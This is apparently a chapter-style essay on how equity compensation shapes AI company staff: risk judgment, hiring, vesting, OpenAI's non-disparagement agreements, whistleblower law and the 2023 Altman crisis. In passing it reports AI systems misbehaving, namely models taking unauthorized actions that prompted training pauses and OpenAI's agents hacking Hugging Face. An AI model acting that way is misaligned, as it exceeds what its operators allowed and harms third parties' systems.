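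Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) acknowledges "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and gives reasons why the couple had no immediate plan to dispose of all of Amodei's shares. The shares carry important votes, so giving them up could affect who governs the company. Karnofsky also couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the president, even without the shares. The second argument applies less strongly to many senior staff, whose careers and friendships would still depend on the company if they sold all their shares.

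No study has measured whether equity changes how AI staff judge risk. Such a study seems feasible, because people hired just before and just after a large funding round do similar work but can hold grants of very different value. If the earlier hires consistently gave lower probabilities of disaster for the same test results, equity would be the likely cause. The company would have to cooperate, since outsiders can't see individual grants.

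### Who applies and who gets hired

Even if shares biased nobody, they could still change a company's outlook by changing who works there. In 2021, recruits to Anthropic joined a new company whose shares might never be worth anything. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore) reports that by late 2026 the company was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, plus equity. People who care about the mission still apply, since they like money too, but pay on this scale also attracts people who would otherwise have had no interest. The proportion who come mainly for the mission therefore probably falls.

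Early employees have more to gain from a higher share price than these newer recruits do. The hypothetical early hire had $375 million at the listing, compared with $2.1 million for the later hire. Biased judgment is therefore mostly a concern with early holders, who may have joined for the mission and since become very rich. The concern about whom the equity attracts applies mostly to later hires.

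Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026). The report also describes a question about values that interviewers have asked candidates. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions, not a fixed script. Two former employees said the question wasn't always part of the interview, but candidates were describing it online by 2025.

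One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer didn't seem to like this answer. But someone can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss. A candidate who admits they would be unhappy might also be more willing to report bad news in a safety review than one who claims not to care about money.

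Candidates' answers become less informative once the answer interviewers hope for is widely known. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of candidates would put the mission first, and that 90% of them give the hoped-for answer. If only 40% of the other candidates give it, then 77% of those who pass would put the mission first. If 90% of the others learn to give it too, that figure drops to 60%, the same as among all candidates, so the interviewer learns nothing. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews, so many of them probably rehearse their answers.

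Candidates also answer the question before they own any shares. Someone can sincerely say they would accept the loss, then feel differently years later, when their stake is worth $50 million and their family has made plans for the money. Choices that cost money, such as turning down a higher offer from a competitor, are better evidence of what people value. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers, so its hiring process gives candidates few other chances to show they would work for less. The question may still help by deterring people who would hate such a decision and warning everyone else that the company might make it.

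### Who stays after a listing

Employees with $100 million no longer need a salary. Some will retire, start companies or give their time to charity, but it's hard to predict how their leaving will affect the commitment of those who remain. If the people who leave are mostly early staff who joined for the mission, the company loses much of its original character. If they are mostly people who were waiting for the money, the remaining staff will be more committed on average.

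On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the prospect of mass departures. Nine days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described tension between "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In early December 2026, about two weeks after the listing, it was too soon to know how many employees would leave.

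The best evidence from other companies comes from *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015), which compares firms that went public with firms that applied to do so and then withdrew. Because the firms that withdrew might have been weaker to begin with, Bernstein used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each application. A falling market leads firms to cancel their listings for reasons that have little to do with their own research.

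Going public reduced the quality of a firm's inventions by about 40% over five years, measured by how often later patents cited them, though the number of patents didn't change. Key inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less important work. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school about an earlier version of the research, reported that departures rose by about 18% and that the quality of work by those who stayed fell by 48%.

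Sudden wealth is one explanation for the departures, but Andrews gives others. A listing spreads the profits from future discoveries among more shareholders, so inventors gain less from their next discovery. Executives may also become more cautious under pressure from the stock market. Firms lost more inventors when a separate chairman oversaw the chief executive, which supports this explanation because that arrangement tends to leave the chief executive more exposed to investors.

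Bernstein studied patents, not attitudes to safety, and few inventors in that study probably became as rich as Anthropic's early staff. If the pattern holds at Anthropic, the company will lose some of its most experienced researchers. They are also the people most free to contradict their managers, because they don't need the job. Their replacements would have more to lose, since much of their pay would be in shares they hadn't yet earned.

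### Caution among people with large stakes

People can own shares in an AI company and still worry about its risks. On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop, which could cost anyone with shares a lot of money.

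Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic before any of his equity had vested, also believes that his former colleagues' fears are genuine. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this is not a marketing stunt. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would under pressure.

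This is good evidence that large holdings don't prevent people from seeing or voicing danger. It doesn't rule out a smaller bias, because nobody knows what the same employees would think if they owned no shares. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 20% might put it at 10% and still be very worried. The employees in the November report are also anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether the most worried people hold large stakes or have any say over releases.

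Company decisions are a harder test than opinions because they can cost shareholders money. Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology. It also limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios cautions that these choices may not have reduced revenue overall, since the Claude app reached the top of the American download charts after the dispute with the military. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models. Both were reportedly also working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that it had started training one on August 28.

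## Vesting, forfeiture and the cost of speaking out

An employee who decides that a model is dangerous can object, resign or warn the public. At a private AI company, any of these could cost them much of their wealth, because the company controls when they come to own their equity and whether they can sell it.

Jacob Coxon had no vested equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, because he had worked there for four months and staff must stay for six before any equity vests, Axios reported. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Leaving when he did made his warning more credible, since he had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Few of his colleagues could do the same while losing so little, because people who have stayed longer usually have more to lose.

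### Why companies make employees wait

Companies use vesting mainly to keep people from leaving. Suppose two founders split a company equally and one quits after three months. Without vesting, that person would keep half the company while the other spent the next ten years building it. Under the standard schedule, the founder who quit would keep nothing, because no shares vest until the end of the first year, a wait that startups call a cliff. The same reasoning applies to employees, who are expensive to recruit and may need months to become useful.

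Vesting can also help a company's mission. Safety research suffers if the researchers keep leaving, and unvested shares make it harder for a less careful competitor to hire them away. But an engineer who resigns in protest loses their unvested shares, just like one who leaves for a higher salary.

OpenAI removed its one-year cliff in December 2025, so new employees earn equity from their first day. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, suggests that the company was more worried about missing top recruits than about someone leaving after six months with a considerable sum. Under a four-year schedule without a cliff, a person who left after four months, as Coxon did, would keep about a twelfth of their grant. The change means employees forfeit less equity if they resign in their first year, but it doesn't help someone who joined two years ago and still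 has half a grant to earn.

### How a private company controls vested shares

Employees can lose vested options too, because many option contracts give them only about 90 days after leaving to buy their shares. In the United States, they may then owe tax on the difference between the exercise price and the current value, even if they can't sell any shares to pay it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) describes this tax problem as a growing source of frustration at companies that stay private for years.

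Borrowing against the shares may not be possible either. OpenAI (2025) bars anyone from transferring its equity without written consent and treats transfers without it as void. The ban covers pledging shares as security for a loan. OpenAI also treats "forward" contracts, in which a holder typically promises to hand over shares later, as a violation. Companies have ordinary reasons for these rules, such as controlling who owns their shares and complying with securities law.

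Tender offers are the main way for employees to get cash for their shares before a listing. The company decides when to hold one, who can take part and how much each person can sell. Some contracts also allow the company to buy back or cancel vested equity.

### What leaving or objecting can cost

An employee two years into a four-year vesting schedule might hold options on shares now worth $4 million, with a total exercise price of $200,000. If they resign, they lose the unvested half and its $1.9 million pre-tax gain. To keep the vested half, they must pay $100,000 for the shares and, at a 40% tax rate, $760,000 in tax. If they can't raise that $860,000 in time, they lose the vested half too.

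Most people who object don't intend to resign, but they may fear dismissal. The table shows what a 10% risk of dismissal would cost this employee on average. The calculation uses an invented figure of 30% for how much less vested shares are worth to an owner who can't join tender offers.

| Terms on departure | Loss before tax | Average cost of a 10% risk of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Employee loses unvested options only | $1.9 million | $190,000 |
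| Company also bars them from tender offers | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| Company also cancels vested options | $3.8 million | $380,000 |

For comparison, the salaried employee without shares in the earlier example would lose $150,000 if dismissed, or $15,000 on average at a 10% risk.

A competing AI company might offer a new grant to replace some of the lost equity. That helps someone who thinks their employer is unusually careless, but not someone who wants to leave the industry because they think all of it is too dangerous. Resigning also means losing more money as the company succeeds and its share price rises, which may be when its models are becoming more dangerous.

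### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used equity that people had already earned to stop them from criticizing it. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested profit participation units. The agreement banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging its existence was a violation, according to Kelsey Piper's original report in Vox, quoted by Futurism. Employers often offer departing staff extra money in exchange for such promises, but OpenAI offered only to let them keep their vested equity.

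Piper's second report, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (Vox, 2024), draws on hundreds of pages of company documents. In two cases, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign long, complex papers and resisted when they asked for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its approach and told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would still have owned the equity, but he would have had no practical way to sell it while the company stayed private. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called threats to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

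Most people gave in and signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence. He believed that by refusing he was giving up his equity, which he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep the right to criticize OpenAI, though he didn't yet know what he would say and wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. A confidentiality agreement from when he joined still limited what he could reveal, so refusing mainly preserved his freedom to express opinions.

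Vox published its first report on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman apologized the next day, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But in April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents for the company that handled staff equity. The documents allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and to choose who could sell in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

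The signature doesn't prove that Altman knew, because executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration supporting a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

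On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees, not all. Kokotajlo's vested equity was therefore safe. OpenAI's valuation has since risen about tenfold, so the people who refused to sign risked far more than they could have known.

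The threat worked even though OpenAI says it never carried it out. It may also have deterred current employees, who had good reason to expect similar terms when they left. But one person's refusal and a week of publicity ended a practice that had lasted about five years.

### What former OpenAI staff can say and sell

Ending the cancellation threat did not immediately give former employees an equal chance to sell. In at least two tender offers, they could sell up to $2 million each while current employees could sell $10 million, according to *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), Newsio's repost of CNBC's reporting. They also typically had to wait months longer. People who had joined competitors couldn't take part in the official offers and had to sell through separate deals with OpenAI or buyers it had approved. OpenAI said the law required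 it to give every seller in a tender offer the same sensitive information, including details of its business with Microsoft.

Former staff also worried about a clause that allowed OpenAI to buy back their equity at any time for its "fair market value". When they received their units, they had told the tax authorities that the fair market value was $0, as is common for equity that is only a claim on future profits. They feared that OpenAI might use the same figure to take their equity for nothing. OpenAI said it had never done so.

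Later in June 2024, OpenAI agreed to give current and former staff the same sales limit, let people who worked at competitors take part in tender offers, and stop enforcing the buyback clause. Current staff still get priority if people want to sell more shares than investors want to buy, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Fortune (2024) noted that under the new rules, even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned in that December's tender offer.

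Most former employees can now criticize OpenAI without endangering their vested equity, but they still can't reveal confidential information. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former AI employees published a letter about these restrictions. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that his only specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that Microsoft had reportedly released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Outsiders can't tell whether confidentiality kept him from giving more detail or he had no worse incident to report.

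### How share sales have weakened the hold

An employee who has already sold several million dollars of equity can more easily afford to lose their job. In OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, each person could sell up to $30 million, three times the earlier limit for current staff.

Tender offers also help the company keep its staff. Wilson reports that they have eased the pressure on employees whose wealth is in shares they can't sell. People who can sell some shares each year may be happy to stay and earn more. In the example above, selling the vested half would remove the risk that the company could cancel it or prevent its sale, but the employee would still lose $1.9 million by leaving.

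Anthropic has held fewer sales, partly because it is younger. It ran its first in May 2025 and another in early 2026, when investors valued it at about $350 billion. It went public that November, but staff can sell their shares only in stages. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% becomes eligible after the company's 2026 earnings. Someone with $10 million in eligible shares could therefore sell $1 million at once and $3.5 million after the earnings, but would have to wait longer to sell the rest.

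This lock-up doesn't depend on what employees say or whether they stay. Employees who resign keep their vested shares and can sell them later without asking Anthropic to arrange a buyer, which makes criticism much safer than it was under OpenAI's old terms. Unvested stock and the share price are still reasons to keep quiet.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about 21%. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that the billions of shares still under lock-up could lower the price over the following year. During the lock-up, an employee who publicly calls a model unsafe could reduce the value of shares that they and their colleagues cannot yet sell. Colleagues might resent that, even if the company took no action against the employee.

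### Research on whistleblowers

Employees are an important source of information about corporate wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American stock markets. Of the employees the researchers could name, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result.

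Money also seemed to affect who came forward. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, and federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money it recovers. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that a reward can make up for a damaged career.

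Equity could discourage employees from speaking out by making silence more profitable. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, found that companies granted more options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. Among companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations.

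The obvious interpretation is that employees kept quiet because exposing the fraud would have made their options worthless. Some of the companies may even have granted the options to keep them quiet. But a company with an inflated share price might hand out more options anyway, and employees who feel well paid may be less inclined to complain about anything. The researchers could study only misconduct that eventually came to light, so if options sometimes kept a fraud hidden for good, the true effect would be larger than they found.

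An AI company that concealed a dangerous test result would put its staff in a similar position, with much more money at stake for each of them. They would also be less likely to receive a reward for exposing it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million, so it would have to collect between about $6 million and $19 million to replace the $1.9 million in the example. The SEC would also have to find a violation of securities law, such as misleading investors, and a model can endanger the public without any such violation.

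### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to people who report such dangers. It covers employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it should include most risk evaluators, the people who help decide whether a model is safe to build or release. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

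The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply nationwide and cover a broader group of workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay, and compensation for other losses.

Neither measure specifically guarantees unvested equity. Under SB 53, a dismissed employee could ask a court to block the dismissal, or argue that the lost shares were part of the harm. Under the federal bill, an employee who got their job back could resume vesting, but a court might have to decide whether back pay included shares that would have vested in the meantime. Someone who resigns voluntarily because they think the company is dangerous would normally lose their unvested shares under either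 measure.

The risk of speaking out also depends on whom an employee tells. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect those disclosures, but withheld judgment on the firings because so few facts were public.

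The researchers argued in an open letter that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Some of the information reportedly concerned OpenAI's infrastructure architecture, which a company can have good reasons to keep secret.

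Outside specialists may understand a technical danger better than a government office. Korbak said he was OpenAI's technical contact when METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics said OpenAI had given METR too little time and access. An employee who agreed would have legal protection for reporting a qualifying concern to the attorney general, but would risk their job and unvested shares by giving METR the documents it lacked.

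## How staff shareholders act together: OpenAI in November 2023

An employee who objects alone can lose their job and much of their equity while the company carries on. If nearly all employees threaten to leave at once, the directors have to respond, because the company may not survive the departures. OpenAI's staff made this threat in November 2023, after the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. Altman returned in less than five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

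### The superstakeholder argument

Amoral drift is the gradual loss of a company's social commitments under financial pressure. Hart and Zingales predicted it for publicly traded companies. Shareholders with few votes may sell to a less responsible buyer, so directors who want to keep control may drop costly commitments, such as a promise not to pollute, before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximize share value, which Hart and Zingales consider a mistake.

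Hart and Zingales' remedies take power from shareholders. A founder could write the social commitment into the charter, issue shares with unequal voting rights, or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI put its business under a nonprofit board that owed no duty to investors, and Anthropic gave trustees who own no shares the power to elect most of its directors.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. A private startup has few outside shareholders and little to fear from hostile bidders. But it is short of cash, so it pays scarce engineers in equity. OpenAI also gave Microsoft, its supplier of computing power, a large claim on its profits. The chapter calls such workers and suppliers superstakeholders. Like shareholders, they gain from higher profits, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing something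 it can't replace.

At most companies, employees have reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit because it can lead to lower wages and layoffs. The chapter argues that staff at AI companies worry less about either because other companies would quickly hire them. Fortune (2023) reported that during the crisis at OpenAI, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left. The chapter argues that when nothing offsets employees' interest in the company's value, they can push it away from its mission even when shareholders can't. It therefore considers ways to change how staff are paid as well as who controls the board.

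The argument contains two claims that need separate evidence. One is that staff have power because the company can't replace them, which would be true even if they earned only salaries. The other is that equity leads them to use this power for profit. The events of November 2023 are strong evidence of that power, but it is much harder to tell how far equity explains how staff used it. The chapter describes its account of their motives as speculative.

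### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman, cofounder Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent directors. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and its legal duty was to the nonprofit's purpose.

That autumn, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence to support his complaints about Altman. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman.

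On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

Employees had been about to sell some of their equity. The Information reported that investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of it, and possibly more, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the purchase on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if he returned.

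Over the weekend, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would defeat its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's deposition. The directors also briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run both companies, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday, the board confirmed that Altman would not return and appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.

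Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had set up a subsidiary to employ them within 24 hours and had estimated that matching the pay and equity of the staff who followed could cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported.

In a letter circulated on Monday, employees said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The signatories said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. More than 500 had signed when Fortune (2023) first reported the number. By Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees (94%) had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Murati and Sutskever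 both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", as PYMNTS reported.

Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Twitter chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined. Fortune said both had a reputation for being friendlier to investors. Altman had suggested this three-member board to Nadella by text message, and Nadella later acknowledged vetoing some candidates and approving others, according to California Insider. The employees' threat gave Altman his leverage, but most of them had no part in choosing the board that would oversee him.

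The share sale closed in February 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the final valuation as $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. It calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but the increase is about 176%. Units worth $1 million at the earlier price were now worth about $2.8 million.

In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board after the law firm WilmerHale completed a review of his dismissal. Fortune (2024) reported that the review found the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board.

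### Five explanations for the staff letter

The employees may have signed the letter to protect their equity, but there are at least four other plausible explanations, and each predicts something different about who would sign.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Protecting their equity | People with more equity are more likely to sign, and fewer sign if the share sale is safe without Altman |
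| Loyalty to Altman | People sign at personal cost and are happy to follow Altman to Microsoft |
| The board's silence | People who know the board's reasons are less likely to sign |
| Peer pressure | Holdouts give in as the list grows, and some signatories have private doubts |
| Fear for the company | People sign even if they distrust Altman or own little equity |

Staff had a lot of money at stake in their equity. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, estimated at the time that key employees' profit participation units would have been worth at least $10 million per person in the planned sale. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports court evidence that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying staff for their equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's stake, or $29 billion with it. That $25 billion averages about $32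 million across 770 people, though the real distribution was surely very uneven. The planned sale would have turned only about $1 billion into cash, so most of this wealth depended on OpenAI's future.

Some employees said they were worried about losing money and did not want to work at Microsoft, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarizes reporting by Business Insider. They wanted the threat to leave for Microsoft to bring Altman back so that they wouldn't have to carry it out.

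Employees could have protected their wealth by leaving if Microsoft had matched their equity in full. But Lightcap's figures were in private messages, and a promise of a job did not bind Microsoft to replace $10 million in equity. Restoring OpenAI as it had been a week earlier probably looked safer.

Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman may be a weaker counterexample than it seems. He had about $4 billion in vested equity, which, as Heath notes, suggests that he was OpenAI's largest individual shareholder. But he testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he may not have realized that the vote would put his fortune at risk. He changed sides once the company seemed likely to collapse. He said that he wanted to save OpenAI and had not been concerned about his equity, but the collapse would also have cost him billions, so either motive could explain the change.

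Some signatories could have lost their work visas by resigning, and Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk to get Sam Altman*, treats this as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired. This is reasonable evidence, but these employees also had an unusually strong reason to want OpenAI to survive. Altman was going to Microsoft, so the widespread reluctance to join it suggests that loyalty to him had limits.

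Employees had to judge the dismissal without seeing the board's evidence. Even Nadella couldn't get clear answers from the directors, and he called the episode "amateur city" when he testified in 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, according to Courthouse News. Testimony in that lawsuit, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, made the directors' reasons much clearer. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

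In a deposition quoted by Heath, McCauley confirmed that six issues had contributed to the decision:

- Altman delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the board that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which the directors believed was untrue.
- He didn't tell the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped a joint safety review.
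- He didn't tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- He misrepresented the legal department's advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

Fortune (2026) reported that Toner told the court the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted the misunderstandings, according to California Insider.

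A detailed statement might have persuaded some employees, especially those who worked on safety, but it might also have failed under scrutiny. Sutskever admitted that he had relied heavily on Murati's account without checking it with others involved, and he described the process as rushed. The board's silence may explain much of the anger, but it can't explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, since they knew the allegations best.

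**Peer pressure.** Colleagues called and messaged some people who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. Nobody has published a count of how many people signed reluctantly. Holding out would have been uncomfortable when more than nine in ten people at the company had signed, and signing was fairly safe because the board couldn't dismiss them all.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart. She feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Her testimony shows that at least one person signed to protect the mission as she understood it.

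This fear was partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI was in danger mainly because its staff were threatening to leave, and each new signature increased that danger. An employee who would have preferred Altman to go might still sign on Monday, once 500 colleagues had made clear they wouldn't stay without him.

Most signatories probably had more than one of these motives. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing when each employee signed with how much equity they held. If people with large vested stakes signed much earlier than colleagues in similar jobs with smaller stakes, that would support the financial explanation. OpenAI may have these records, but it has not published them. Outsiders also don't know the stakes of the roughly 45 employees who had not signed by Tuesday.

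### Why the board gave in

The directors' reasons are better documented than the employees'. According to California Insider, Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made the directors rethink how they could best serve the nonprofit's mission. The offer made the employees' threat to leave much more believable, which gave Altman more leverage. The board had the legal power to refuse, but it might have been left controlling a nonprofit with hardly any staff.

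This supports the chapter's claim about leverage, but ordinary investors seem to have had more influence than the chapter suggests. Although they couldn't vote the directors out, Thrive could make the employees' payout depend on Altman's return. Fortune also reported that a venture capital firm helped draft the staff letter. Staff equity may therefore give investors powerful allies inside a company whose board they can't control.

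Whether the outcome was amoral drift depends on whether dismissing Altman would have helped the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner said soon afterward that the board wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Altman testified that he returned because he cared about the mission too. Campbell told the jury that OpenAI later became more focused on products and eliminated both of its long-term AI safety teams. Those changes fit the chapter's prediction, but competition and the cost of computing power could have pushed OpenAI in the same direction under another chief executive.

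The employees were also trying to prevent a loss rather than take a gamble. This fits the research by Bova and colleagues, who found less corporate risk-taking where ordinary employees held shares. A workforce with a lot of equity might resist anything that threatens the company's survival, whether a reckless product launch or a board that wants to slow down.

### How shared ownership affects cooperation

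One signature among 700 makes little difference, so an employee's financial reason to sign is weaker than it looks. As an invented example, suppose an employee has $3 million in equity and expects it to lose 70% of its value if Altman stays away. If their signature raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth

0.001 × 0.7 × $3 million = $2,100

This is the free-rider problem again. Someone who cared only about money would have little reason to take a serious risk for $2,100 and could leave the protest to others. But colleagues who all own equity also have a reason to persuade one another and to resent anyone who doesn't help.

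Yael Hochberg and Laura Lindsey found evidence of this kind of cooperation in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (2010), a study of stock options for employees below executive level. Firms performed better after options gave these employees stronger incentives. The effect was concentrated in firms with fewer employees and in firms that granted options broadly. They interpret this as a sign that coworkers cooperate and monitor one another. OpenAI had both traits in 2023, since it was small and gave equity to most of its staff. However, the study measured profitability and didn't examine revolts against a board.

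### When staff use their power for a public purpose

Employees can also together press a company to give up revenue. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google then announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Many of these employees owned Google shares, but the contract was tiny compared with the company's revenue, so giving it up cost them almost nothing. Asking the staff of an AI company to delay its main product is much harder.

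Former OpenAI employees have since acted together at greater financial risk to themselves. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI's plan to remove the nonprofit from control betrayed its mission. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune that he had more to lose than to gain by taking part, because he would lose money if the lawsuit succeeded. Fortune reported that less than two weeks later, former employees joined the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in an open letter against the plan.

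The nonprofit did keep control in the restructuring later that year, though the former employees were only one of several sources of pressure. They had inside knowledge and public credibility, but they had already left, so they couldn't threaten to resign.

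## Capped returns at OpenAI and how the caps were removed

The restructuring these former employees opposed also removed the caps on what OpenAI's investors and staff could earn. Anything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI announced the caps on returns in March 2019, when it had about 100 employees. It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and knew of no legal structure that would let it raise the money while serving its mission. OpenAI (2019) called its solution a "capped-profit" company, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit's board.

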